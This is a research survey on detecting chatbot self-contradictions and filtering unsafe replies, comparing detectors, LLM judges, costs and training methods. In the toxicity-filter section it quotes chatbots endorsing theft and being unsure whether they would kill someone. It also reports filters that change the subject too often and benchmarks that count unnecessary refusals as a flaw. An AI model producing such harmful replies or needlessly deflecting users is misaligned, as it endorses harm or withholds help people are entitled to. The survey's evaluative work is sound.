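Another way to use the context is to put the missing information into the reply itself. Jin and colleagues, whose rewriting model turned "Neither have I" into a full sentence about Star Wars, give a longer example that shows how the pieces fit together:

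| Chatbot's reply | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| "Mine is johnny cash of course." | "My favorite singer is Johnny Cash, of course." |
| "I never got to see johnny cash play but I wish I did." | No change, apart from capital letters |
| "I have not been since last year though." | "I have not been to Johnny Cash's concert since last year though." |

The first reply answers a question about the chatbot's favourite singer, so "mine" means "my favorite singer". The last follows the user's wish to go to one of Cash's concerts, so "not been" means not been to one of those concerts. Before rewriting, a detector comparing the second and third replies cannot tell that both are about concerts. Afterwards, it only has to infer that someone who has not been to a concert "since last year" went to one last year, which conflicts with never having seen Cash play.

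Jin and colleagues reported that rewriting raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 6.5 points and joint accuracy, which requires both the right verdict and the right evidence, by 4.5 points. The two gains come from different test sets. Jin and colleagues measured both with an ensemble, averaging the detector's scores over rewrites of the conversation by three models. The table shows the effects separately, in per cent. The full set has 1,889 examples, about a quarter of them contradictory.

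| | No rewriting | One rewriting model | Three rewriting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, balanced set | 89.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Area under the curve, full set | 75.4 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Joint accuracy, balanced set | 69.9 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| Joint accuracy, full set | 81.4 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Precision, full set | 73.2 | 73.5 | 80.1 |
| Recall, both sets | 70.6 | 72.9 | 71.7 |

With one rewriting model, the area under the curve rose by about three points on each set. That is the better estimate of what rewriting contributes, because averaging several scores often makes a detector more accurate even without rewriting, and Jin and colleagues did not test that case.

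Rewriting barely reduced the number of missed contradictions. Of 453 contradictions, the detector caught about 320 without rewriting, 330 with one rewriting model and 325 with three. The three-model ensemble mainly reduced false alarms, from about 117 to 81 on the full set.

Jin and colleagues found that the single rewriting model had recovered 15 contradictions, but the net gain was only ten, so the new detector must have missed at least five that the old one caught. Mistakes in rewriting may be one reason. In one conversation, the user is afraid to travel abroad, and the chatbot replies that it has never been to the United States but "would love to". The rewriting model changed this to a wish "to travel internationally", losing the connection with the United States.

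A poor rewriting model can hurt detection much more. When Jin and colleagues also tried one trained on rewritten questions, each following a series of earlier questions and answers, the detector's recall on the balanced set fell from 70.6% to 37.1%. People checked a sample of the rewrites that Jin and colleagues' own model produced for this test, and judged 98% correct and 93% complete enough to understand without the context.

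Even when replies are complete sentences, detecting a contradiction can require reasoning. One chatbot wrote that it had never been to the United States. Later, when a user thought it lived in the southern United States, it replied that it lived "on the south side of the state". Rewriting left the later reply unchanged, and the detector still missed the contradiction. This was one of 13 incomplete replies or conversations in the error analysis that rewriting failed to fix. Jin and colleagues said most of the causes involved arithmetic, logic or common sense, and they considered some cases hard even for people to judge.

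### Contradictions written by ChatGPT

Asking a language model to write contradictions is much faster than collecting chatbots' accidental ones, which people have to find by reading many consistent replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT topics from Wikipedia, such as films, food and sports, and had it write 6,130 short conversations in which one speaker contradicts themselves, each with an explanation of the contradiction. For comparison, they took a similar number of conversations of similar length from two existing collections, DailyDialog and Wizard of Wikipedia, and assumed that these contained no contradictions.

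Fine-tuning on about 9,700 of the conversations had a dramatic effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 in per cent on the remaining 2,728:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 43.2 | 95.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.2 | 96.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 66.7 | 97.5 |

These scores are far higher than any in the tests with chatbots' accidental contradictions, but they may not measure the same skill. ChatGPT wrote every contradictory conversation in the data and none of the consistent ones, so a model could score well by recognising ChatGPT's writing, without comparing any statements. This is an inference from how Wen and colleagues built the dataset, as they did not test for it.

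In their published examples, the two sources can look very different. In the contradictory conversations, one speaker typically asks about a subject, the other rejects it, the first praises it, and the second then agrees enthusiastically. A speaker who finds heavy metal "too noisy and aggressive" soon says that it "showcases unparalleled energy and passion". The examples about scuba diving, tofu and Harry Potter follow the same pattern. A consistent example, about Beijing Opera, does not, and its English is plainer and less polished. Even without relying on writing style, a model could learn to flag any conversation that ends in effusive agreement.

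The fine-tuned models learned something about the contradictions themselves. Wen and colleagues also trained them to explain each conflict and compared the explanations with ChatGPT's. By their automatic measure, 80% to 87% of the explanations were satisfactory, up from 11% to 32% before fine-tuning. People who rated a sample also preferred the fine-tuned models' explanations. A model that only recognised ChatGPT's style could not have named the conflicting statements, although the recurring pattern makes them easier to find. The test can't show whether the models would wrongly flag a consistent conversation by ChatGPT, because it contained none.

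A better test would use the same author for both kinds of conversation. *RankJudge* does this by having one language model write a flawed conversation and a sound one from the same reference documents. The sound conversation must also include a situation where the flaw could have occurred, so that the subject and the user's questions don't reveal which conversation is flawed. A second round of prompts then checks that the flaw appears only in the intended turn and that the documents support everything else. Of 1,200 pairs, covering self-contradiction and six other flaws, 821 passed all the checks.

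The collection by Sato and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. Its contradictory and consistent replies come from the same eight chatbots, but raters judged 58% of BlenderBot 2's labelled replies contradictory and only 3% of ChatGPT's. A detector could therefore learn that text in ChatGPT's style is usually consistent. This shortcut could not have raised the scores in their main test, because they tested on one chatbot at a time, with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent replies from each.

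## How well do large language models find contradictions?

A general language model needs only the conversation, a definition and a question to look for contradictions. Because it doesn't need training on labelled examples, it has no opportunity to learn the style of one dataset's contradictions, as classifiers trained on DECODE apparently did. In 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 reached an F1 of only 20.7% on ABC-Eval, about ten points below a classifier trained on DECODE. Newer models do far better on balanced tests, but much of the improvement disappears when contradictions are as rare as in ordinary conversation.

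### Five models as judges

In *VISTA*, Ashley Lewis and three colleagues at Ohio State University tested five language models on 500 conversations from the collection by Sato and colleagues. In half of them, the chatbot's last reply contradicts something it said earlier. Each model first worked as an LLM judge, reading the whole conversation and giving a verdict. The table shows the results in per cent, with false-alarm rates calculated from the other scores.

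| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 8.0 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 63.6 | 7.2 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 | 74.8 | 35.2 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 | 94.4 | 87.6 | 53.4 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7 | 52.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

Llama's F1 is higher than DeepSeek's, but Llama barely distinguished contradictory replies from consistent ones. It flagged 455 of the 500 replies as contradictory, and flagging all of them would have given an F1 of 66.7%. DeepSeek missed almost half of the contradictions, but 130 of its 150 flags were correct.

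GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o because it caught more of the 250 contradictions, 217 compared with 159. The two models raised almost the same number of false alarms, 20 for GPT-5 and 18 for GPT-4o.

Sato and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on other chatbots' replies, and its average accuracy on this collection was 74.9%. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate than the classifier, DeepSeek was slightly less accurate, and GPT-5 was about 15 percentage points more accurate. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and because the language models, unlike the classifier, had to find the relevant earlier statement.

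### Checking one claim at a time

Lewis and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, which they had designed for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. VISTA uses a language model to process each reply as follows:

1. The model splits the reply into separate claims, using the conversation to work out what each phrase refers to. Assumptions count as claims too. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about what the chatbot knew.
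2. The model compares each claim with the reference document and with a store of claims from earlier turns. It labels the claim verified or unverifiable.
3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (such as opinions and personal experiences), and abstentions such as "I don't know".
4. The program adds verified and out-of-scope claims to the store for use in later turns, and leaves out the rest.

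By default, the model does not receive the conversation itself in steps 2 and 3. The table shows how F1 changed when Lewis and colleagues added the conversation, and when they then removed the stored claims.

| Model | LLM judge | VISTA, default | VISTA with conversation | With conversation, without stored claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
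| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 |

Without the conversation, GPT-5 caught only 38 of the 250 contradictions, because reducing a conversation to a list of claims can remove the context needed to recognize them. In one example, the chatbot's brother lives in the city according to one claim and out of town according to another. Both claims could be true if the chatbot had two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that they are about the same one.

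GPT-4o did much better than GPT-5 on the isolated claims, perhaps because GPT-4o treated them as if there were only one brother. GPT-5 may have applied the definition of a contradiction more literally. The store could also cause missed contradictions. These conversations have no reference documents, so if a model classifies a personal statement as "lacking evidence" instead of "out of scope", the statement never enters the store and later statements can't be checked against it.

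The stored claims helped the weaker models most. DeepSeek and Llama each lost more than 20 points when they had the conversation but not the claims, while GPT-5 lost one. A list of earlier claims seems to help a model that has trouble finding the relevant statement in the conversation.

### From balanced tests to ordinary conversation

GPT-5's F1 of 89.1% applies when half of the replies are contradictory. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the scores at other base rates would be:

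| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 92% | 89% |
| 7.4%, DECODE's unfiltered conversations if the utterance count includes users | 46% | 61% |
| 4.3%, the same conversations if every utterance is a chatbot's | 33% | 47% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% |

On either reading of the DECODE figures, GPT-5 would do better than the RoBERTa classifier, which had a precision of 24% and an F1 of 36% on those conversations. More than half of GPT-5's flags would still be wrong. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 false alarms among 250 consistent replies. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 5% and 12%. At a base rate of 7.4%, precision would be 58% with the lower rate and 37% with the higher one.

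GPT-5 may raise fewer false alarms in ordinary conversation than on Sato and colleagues' collection, because they used a DECODE detector to select replies that looked suspicious. If its false-alarm rate were 2%, precision at the 7.4% base rate would be 78%. But real conversations also contain borderline cases, some of which the collection leaves out.

The best choice of method also depends on the base rate. On the balanced test, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 74.5% as a simple judge to 82.0% with VISTA and the conversation, but its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 19%. At a base rate of 7.4%, the simple judge would have an F1 of about 50%, compared with 39% for VISTA with the conversation.

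Such detections were also often wrong in a small human check. Lewis and colleagues had three annotators label 888 claims from 140 conversations with document-based chatbots, including 20 chosen because VISTA, running on DeepSeek, had reported a contradiction in them. The annotators' consensus marked only eight claims as contradicted, so at least 12 of the 20 reports were wrong by their standard.

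### A newer model, tested on documents

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, one of several stronger models released since GPT-5, on 1,646 texts. Some were news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories into which the dataset's creators had inserted contradictions, and others were step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems. About a third of all the texts contained a contradiction.

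GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on contradictory and on consistent texts, was 77.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This result and its F1 scores imply that it caught about 64% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 9% of the consistent texts.

GPT-5 scored 89.4% by the same measure on chat replies, but its score is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Sol's. In the chat task, any contradiction must involve the last turn, whereas a contradiction in a document could be between any two sentences. Liu and colleagues also asked for a verdict without an explanation, which may have lowered GPT-6 Sol's score. Still, the GPT-6 Sol result shows that a recent model can miss about a third of the contradictions in a text when it has to find both conflicting statements.

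Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each instead of writing an answer. The best decision model, Perplexity Decider, had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%. Another, jev, missed 49% of the contradictions in documents and 81% of those in reasoning problems.

### Shifts of emphasis

The contradictions in *RankJudge* are more subtle than those in the chat test. In one example, a "primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors". Zhenwei Tang and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of conversations about research papers or financial reports, one sound and one flawed, and tested 21 language models on it. To get credit, a model had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

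Tang and colleagues rated the judges in much the same way as chess players, with the conversation pairs as their opponents. A judge wins if all three of its answers are correct. If the judge's rating is *R*ⱼ and the pair's rating is *R*ₚ, the estimated probability of a win is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₚ − *R*ⱼ) / 400)).

Here are four of the ratings, with the estimated chance of success on a pair rated 1500:

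| Judge | Rating | Chance of three correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% |

These ratings are indirect evidence about contradictions, because only 88 of the 652 pairs contained one. The rest had six other types of flaw. Unnecessary refusals and invented answers were the easiest to identify, contradictions were in between, and failures to ask for clarification were the hardest.

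Some failures also came from naming the wrong type of flaw. The weakest judges often labelled contradictions as "evasion", meaning an answer that avoids the question, and overused this label by as much as 42 percentage points. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring judges to name the type of flaw, the ranking of the judges hardly changed.

GPT-5.5 placed second partly because it wrote the conversations. In a smaller test with conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in both tests. Developers should therefore use different models to write and judge test conversations, or expect a model that judges its own conversations to score too high.

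Choosing between two conversations is easier than detecting flaws in a live chatbot, because exactly one of the two is always flawed. Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation separately, from 1 to 10, on a sample of 100 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over four points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than one point, which would make it hard to set a useful threshold.

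### Changes of plan

A chatbot that follows a user's new instructions may have to depart from what it wrote earlier. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) gives the example of a user who is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Fueling your day" and then asks to change it to "Relax and unwind" for a decaf line. If the chatbot first describes the customers as energetic young professionals and later as people who want a calm morning, it has only followed the user's instructions.

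Their system keeps a running graph of what the conversation has established. A language model turns each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). It also records whether the statement is a fact, advice or a hypothesis, and whether the subject can have several such properties at once. The rest of the system is an ordinary program that compares new statements with earlier ones about the same thing. It looks for these conflicts in order, and the first one it finds determines the penalty:

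1. One statement contains a negation and the other does not, as in "slows metabolism" and "has no effect on metabolic rate".
2. The relations are opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases".
3. The numbers differ.
4. The objects differ although only one can be correct.
5. The statements are similar but don't quite match, which earns a smaller penalty.

If the user's message contains a phrase such as "change that to" or "instead use", the program finds the earlier statement that the user wants to replace and leaves it out of the comparison, but keeps it in the graph for later turns. The program looks for these phrases only in the user's message, so it apparently does not make the same exception when a chatbot says it has changed its mind.

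Shil and Samui report an average F1 of 79.8% for their graph, compared with 60.4% for a GPT-4o judge that read the conversation history. This is weak evidence that the graph is better, because they wrote the six test conversations themselves and aimed each one at a single mechanism in their system. The scores also cover only the five types of conflict, so they don't measure how reliably the system recognises revisions.

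The last rule in the list could cause many false alarms. In a worked example from Shil and Samui, a chatbot that has been discussing breakfast and metabolism adds that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. Nothing contradicts this, but its similarity to the earlier statements lowers the logic score from 1 to 0.55. Under the published rules, any turn with a logic score below 0.60 fails, yet the example describes this turn as passing.

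The system also seems a poor fit for small talk. It skips generic subjects such as "I" and "you" when comparing statements, but "I am a stay at home mom" and "I don't have any kids yet" share only the word "I". Shil and Samui acknowledge that it may miss contradictions that depend on common sense.

### Conflicts that users don't mention

Users often change their minds without saying so. In one example, a user asks for a holiday plan for "my wife and kids", then requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. A chatbot that recommends both may seem to contradict its own family-friendly plan, even though the conflict began with the user's requests. A phrase filter like the one in SKG-Eval wouldn't help, because the user never mentions a change.

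*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) introduces a test of 300 such conversations in English and Chinese. Models had to decide whether the user's latest message fitted the earlier requests (87 cases), openly revised them (86) or conflicted with them without the user saying so (127). The table gives recall for the unmarked conflicts and the average F1 over the three labels, both as percentages.

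| Model | Recall, unmarked conflicts | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 65.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 12.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on examples from an older method | 82.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the new examples | 84.1 | 81.0 |

The models usually treated unmarked conflicts as normal conversation. They did even worse when Wang and colleagues had 16 models reply to 60 of the conflicting messages without asking them to look for conflicts. On average, the replies acknowledged the conflict only 19.8% of the time, and the best model's replies did so 31.7% of the time.

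The new training set contains 2,487 examples. To write a conflicting message, a language model first lists the user's requirements, including implied ones such as "suitable for children". It then invents an incompatible requirement and writes a message that implies it. Further checks compare both the requirements and the finished text. Without the checks on the requirements, the trained model's recall dropped from 84.1% to 24.4%.

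Training on examples from an older method raised recall almost as much, to 82.7%. The main advantage of the new examples is therefore fewer mistakes on the other two kinds of message.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning what Wang and colleagues count as a contradiction, since the model was trained on examples made to their definition. The example is a likely misunderstanding but not a strict contradiction, because parents can book a babysitter and go to a jazz show. GPT-5.5's recall of 11.0% may partly reflect a narrower definition of contradiction.

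Large models also have difficulty with a related task, finding disagreements that the people in a collaborative conversation haven't noticed. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) reports that none of nine models, including GPT-5.4, had an F1 above 49.5%, even when they probed the conversation with multiple-choice questions. Probing raised their scores by 6 to 18 points compared with asking them to list the disagreements.

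### The cost of judging every reply

The first four rows of this table come from Shil and Samui, who measured 1,000 turns of conversation. The last two are calculated from the costs that Liu and colleagues report for documents and reasoning problems, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of chat.

| Detector | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Seconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the conversation history | $27.10 | 1.40 |
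| GPT-4o, latest turn only | $12.40 | 0.90 |
| SKG-Eval | $0.71 | 0.31 |
| ECoh, a small model that judges coherence | no fee, but needs a small GPU | 0.18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.72 | 2.20 |
| Perplexity Decider | $0.016 | 0.28 |

Judging every reply from a service that sends a million a day would cost about $27,000 a day with GPT-4o when it is given the conversation history, $2,700 with GPT-6 Sol and $16 with Perplexity Decider. ECoh would need about 50 hours of computing time, but it can't replace a contradiction detector because its average F1 on the six conversations by Shil and Samui was only 38.2%.

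The delay also matters if the detector has to approve each reply before the user receives it. Two seconds is a noticeable wait in a chat. VISTA is even slower, at ten seconds to three minutes per conversation in its most demanding test, so it is better suited to checking conversations afterwards.

Costs rise quickly with the length of a conversation, because an LLM judge has to process the history again for every new reply. In a conversation of 30 turns of 50 tokens each, half of them written by the chatbot, judging all 15 replies means processing 12,000 tokens, eight times the length of the conversation. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, that costs 2.4 cents, plus the instructions and the verdicts. An utterance-based classifier would process nearly as much text, about 10,500 tokens across 105 pairs of replies, but with a much smaller model.

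A developer could save money by sending the judge only the replies that a small classifier flags. In DECODE's unfiltered conversations, the RoBERTa classifier flagged about 23% of the chatbots' replies. However, it missed 26% of contradictions, and the judge would never receive those. If GPT-5 were the judge and the two detectors made independent mistakes, the pair would catch about 64% of contradictions, and 77% of the final flags would be correct at a base rate of 7.4%. The real share of correct flags would probably be lower, because the judge is more likely to wrongly flag a consistent reply if the classifier did too.

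## Does filtering with a detector make a chatbot better?

A developer can use a detector to replace flagged replies with something harmless, to pick the best-scoring reply from several candidates, or to label training data so that the chatbot learns to write fewer faulty replies. Human raters have confirmed a large improvement from replacing toxic replies, but only a small one from choosing replies by their contradiction scores. Most of the evidence on training against contradictions comes from automatic scores.

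### Replacing flagged replies

Xu and colleagues filtered BlenderBot with their toxicity classifiers. When the classifiers flagged a user's message or the chatbot's draft reply, the chatbot sent "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The suggestion became part of the conversation history, so the chatbot could continue if the user accepted. A guard model could replace the classifiers without any other change.

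In one test conversation, a user described going to the park to take people's belongings when they weren't looking. BlenderBot replied without the filter, "That sounds like a lot of fun." With the filter, it suggested talking about Cheetos.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke versions of BlenderBot, and cut each off partway. Every filtered version wrote the next reply, and three raters judged whether it was acceptable. In a separate test with friendly conversations, people chose which of two chatbots they would rather have a long conversation with. All figures in the table are percentages.

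| Filter on BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to provocation | Changes of subject in friendly chat | People who preferred it to unfiltered BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | none | not applicable |
| Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier | 78.2 | 4.9 | 55 |
| Reddit model, no BAD data | 87.2 | 2.6 | 45 |
| Reddit model, plus machine-labelled data | 83.9 | 0.3 | 51 |
| Classifier trained on BAD | 94.4 | 0.3 | 47 |
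| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3 | 8.0 | 37 |
| BAD and sensitive-topic classifiers together | 96.6 | 4.8 | 51 |

The classifier trained on BAD reduced the number of unacceptable replies from 81 to 10. Adding the classifier for sensitive topics, such as politics, religion and medical advice, removed about four more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results probably overstate how well the filter would withstand a determined user. The BAD classifier was trained on other conversations from the same collection effort. The test conversations were also fixed in advance, so nobody could search for the new filter's weak points the way workers did with each new classifier in 2019.

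A chatbot could also pass this test by changing the subject every time, which is why the other two columns matter. People preferred plain BlenderBot to the version with the sensitive-topic classifier by 63% to 37%, the only statistically significant preference in the table. The version with the classifier changed the subject in 8% of replies, often enough to be annoying. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because another version, which combined the topic classifier with the Reddit model, also changed the subject in 8% of replies, and people liked it exactly as much as plain BlenderBot. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

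The BAD filter changed the subject so rarely in these conversations that people were comparing two nearly identical chatbots. Its result of 47% therefore doesn't show that people enjoy the changes of subject. The comparison also didn't test how users feel when the filter intervenes often, for instance in a serious discussion of racism.

Some harmful replies still got through. The filtered chatbot said it lived in the United States and hated it there when asked whether it had a least favourite country. When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it called this "a tough question" and said it didn't know if it could. The unfiltered BlenderBot gave the same two answers.

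Changing the subject can itself be a bad response. If a user mentions wanting to die, a chatbot should not suggest talking about an unrelated topic such as Cheetos. Xu and colleagues did not address how to reply to such messages. Even for abuse, the best response is unclear. In one study they review, users enjoyed a chatbot more when it answered abuse apologetically. In another, declining to discuss the subject and using the user's name worked best to prevent further abuse.

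### Building the filter into the chatbot

A separate filter needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to train BlenderBot to behave as if it had one.

The simplest method is to delete toxic examples from the training data. In a test on a smaller chatbot with 400 million parameters, the 2019 classifier flagged 15.9% of replies to Reddit threads when the chatbot was trained on all the data. This fell to 11.1% after removing the posts of people who often wrote toxic messages, and to 5.8% after removing every example with a toxic message or reply. Evidently much of the toxic text came from people who were usually civil.

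A chatbot trained only on polite conversation may not have learned how to respond to an insult, and might copy it. The "baked-in" method therefore keeps the hostile messages in the training data but changes the replies the chatbot learns. In one example, somebody calls a man ugly, and the method replaces the original reply, "So are you!", with a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. A classifier finds the examples to change before training, and the finished chatbot runs without it.

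The table compares the full-sized versions. The first two columns come from replies to Reddit threads, and the last from the same 180 provocative conversations as before.

| Version of BlenderBot | Replies the 2019 classifier flagged | Changes of subject | Acceptable to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | none | 55.0% |
| Baked in by fine-tuning | 0.9% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| The same, with labels from the semi-supervised classifier | 1.6% | 53.2% | 78.3% |
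| Baked in from the start of training | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.3% |

The baked-in method helped, but less than a filter. As a filter, the classifier that supplied the labels for the second row raised the share of acceptable replies to 87.2%. The fine-tuned chatbot achieved a little under two-thirds of that improvement. It almost never changed the subject in friendly chat, and people did not significantly prefer the original chatbot to it. They did prefer the original to a version trained to give a fixed apology, by 60% to 40%.

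Of the three baked-in versions, the one with the fewest replies flagged by the classifier also had the fewest acceptable replies when crowdworkers tried to provoke it. It changed the subject in response to nearly every Reddit thread, so the classifier had almost nothing to flag, but it changed the subject too rarely with the crowdworkers. It may have learned to recognise Reddit threads instead of harmful messages. The two tests used different conversations, so their percentages need not match, but using the classifier to choose between the three versions would have meant choosing the worst one.

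### Choosing among candidate replies

A chatbot can usually continue a conversation in many ways, so a developer can also use a detector to choose among them. A much cruder approach is to forbid certain words, but a chatbot can still write offensive replies with ordinary words. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from using words on one list of obscenities, the classifier flagged 9.1% of its replies to Reddit threads, down only slightly from 10.0%.

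Nie and colleagues used their best contradiction detector, the utterance-based RoBERTa model trained on DECODE, to re-rank BlenderBot's candidate replies and select the one with the lowest contradiction score. They generated candidates with either beam search or sampling. Beam search builds a reply word by word, keeping the ten most probable versions. Sampling picks each word partly at random, and they used it to produce 40 candidates. For comparison, they also sampled 20 replies and sent the most probable one, without using the detector.

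| How BlenderBot chose its reply | Contradictions, by the detector's count | Contradictions, by human count |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Most probable of 20 samples | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Beam search, re-ranked by the detector | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Sampling, re-ranked by the detector | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Re-ranking the samples eliminated almost all contradictions as counted by the detector, but about a fifth as counted by people. Re-ranking the beam search results reduced the detector's count less because the ten candidates were often slight rewordings of one another, so if the detector flagged the first, it tended to flag the rest too.

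Before re-ranking, the detector's count was within three percentage points of the human count for every method. It became misleading only when the detector also chose the replies. Here is an invented example. Suppose 12 of 40 candidates contradict something the chatbot wrote earlier, and the detector catches nine of them. It also wrongly flags five of the 28 consistent candidates:

| Candidates | Flagged | Passed |
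|---|---|---|
| 12 contradictory | 9 | 3 |
| 28 consistent | 5 | 23 |

The chatbot then sends one of the 26 candidates that passed. If the same detector checks that reply again, it will find no contradiction, however accurate the detector is, because it has already passed the reply. But three of the 26 are contradictory, so a random choice among them would produce a contradiction 12% of the time.

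The human count of 25.6% was about twice the figure in this example. One likely reason is that a detector's mistakes are not independent. If it misses a conflict in one candidate because it can't do the arithmetic or work out what "Neither have I" refers to, it will probably miss the same conflict in other candidates. Picking the candidate with the lowest score may even favour the contradictions the detector is worst at recognising.

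Nie and colleagues warn that their 1.1% is probably too optimistic for this reason. Xu and colleagues make the same argument about toxicity filters. A filter looks perfect if its own classifier also scores the replies. If a different classifier scores them, the result depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. Xu and colleagues therefore relied on human raters to evaluate their filtered chatbots.

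The human counts also call for caution because half of the test conversations came from places where BlenderBot had contradicted itself, which makes the rates far higher than in ordinary chat. If re-ranking also removed a fifth of contradictions in ordinary chat, a chatbot that contradicted itself in 5% of replies would do so in 4%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since most candidate replies in an ordinary conversation are already consistent.

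Sampling without a detector helped about as much as adding a detector to beam search (31.8% compared with 32.0%). This comparison may favour sampling, because BlenderBot normally uses beam search and half the conversations were included because its original reply was contradictory. A different method might avoid some of those contradictions just by producing a different reply. Still, the fairest measure of what the detector adds to sampling is the drop from 31.8% to 25.6%, or only 3.4 points when compared with sending the most probable of 20 samples. The test used only the conversations with BlenderBot, a fraction of the 764 in the collection, so differences of this size could partly be chance.

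Human raters also counted only contradictions. A vague reply such as "That's interesting, tell me more" rarely contradicts anything, so a chatbot could improve on this measure while becoming duller.

### Re-ranking in live conversations

Blender-Decode, one of the four chatbots in ABC-Eval, is the version of BlenderBot that re-ranks its replies with a DECODE classifier. Finch and colleagues required every chatbot they considered to reply within ten seconds, so re-ranking was fast enough for live use.

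Finch and colleagues tested four chatbots, including Blender-Decode, which uses a detector to re-rank the original BlenderBot's replies. Consistency faults were common in all four, at about 5% of replies overall, so re-ranking did not solve the problem. Students in a small pilot gave Blender-Decode the highest average rating, 4.1 out of 5 over ten conversations, compared with 3.8 for BlenderBot 2. Neither result shows the effect of re-ranking alone, because the study did not include the original BlenderBot without it. BlenderBot 2 is a different model, and the other two chatbots differ even more. A fair test would give people the same chatbot with and without the detector, as Xu and colleagues did for toxicity.

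Removing self-contradictions would probably make conversations better. In ABC-Eval, they were among the faults that best predicted how students rated a conversation, and they explained differences in ratings that other faults did not. But several other faults were more common:

| Fault | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Contradicting or misunderstanding common sense | 15–20% |
| Bringing up something irrelevant | 10–20%, depending on the chatbot |
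| Ignoring what the user just said | about 10% |
| Lacking empathy or misreading emotions | 5–15% |

Even a perfect contradiction detector would have left most of these problems in place. A toxicity filter would have made almost no difference in these conversations, since the chatbots hardly ever wrote anything offensive.

### Making contradictions less probable

Re-ranking can't help if every candidate is contradictory. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the labelled pairs in Dialogue NLI to train the model to give such replies lower probability.

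A chatbot normally learns by making the replies in its training data more probable. Let *p*ₜ be the probability it gives to word *t* of a reply, considering the conversation and the words before it. Ordinary training minimises the likelihood loss,

*L*₊ = −Σₜ log *p*ₜ,

which is small when the chatbot gives each word a high probability. Unlikelihood training adds a second loss for contradictory replies,

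*L*₋ = −Σₜ log(1 − *p*ₜ),

which is small when each word has a low probability. If the chatbot gives a word in a contradictory reply a probability of 0.9, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds only 0.1. The total is *L*₊ + α*L*₋, where the developer chooses α to set how strongly to discourage contradictions.

Li and colleagues applied the first loss to entailing and neutral sentences and the second to contradictory ones. They measured the results mainly with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the chatbot chooses among at each step. A sentence with lower perplexity is more probable.

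| Measure | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictory sentences | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral sentences | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Neutral sentence more probable than contradictory one | 18% | 78% |
| The same, after a full conversation | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity of ordinary conversation | 11.4 | 11.9 |

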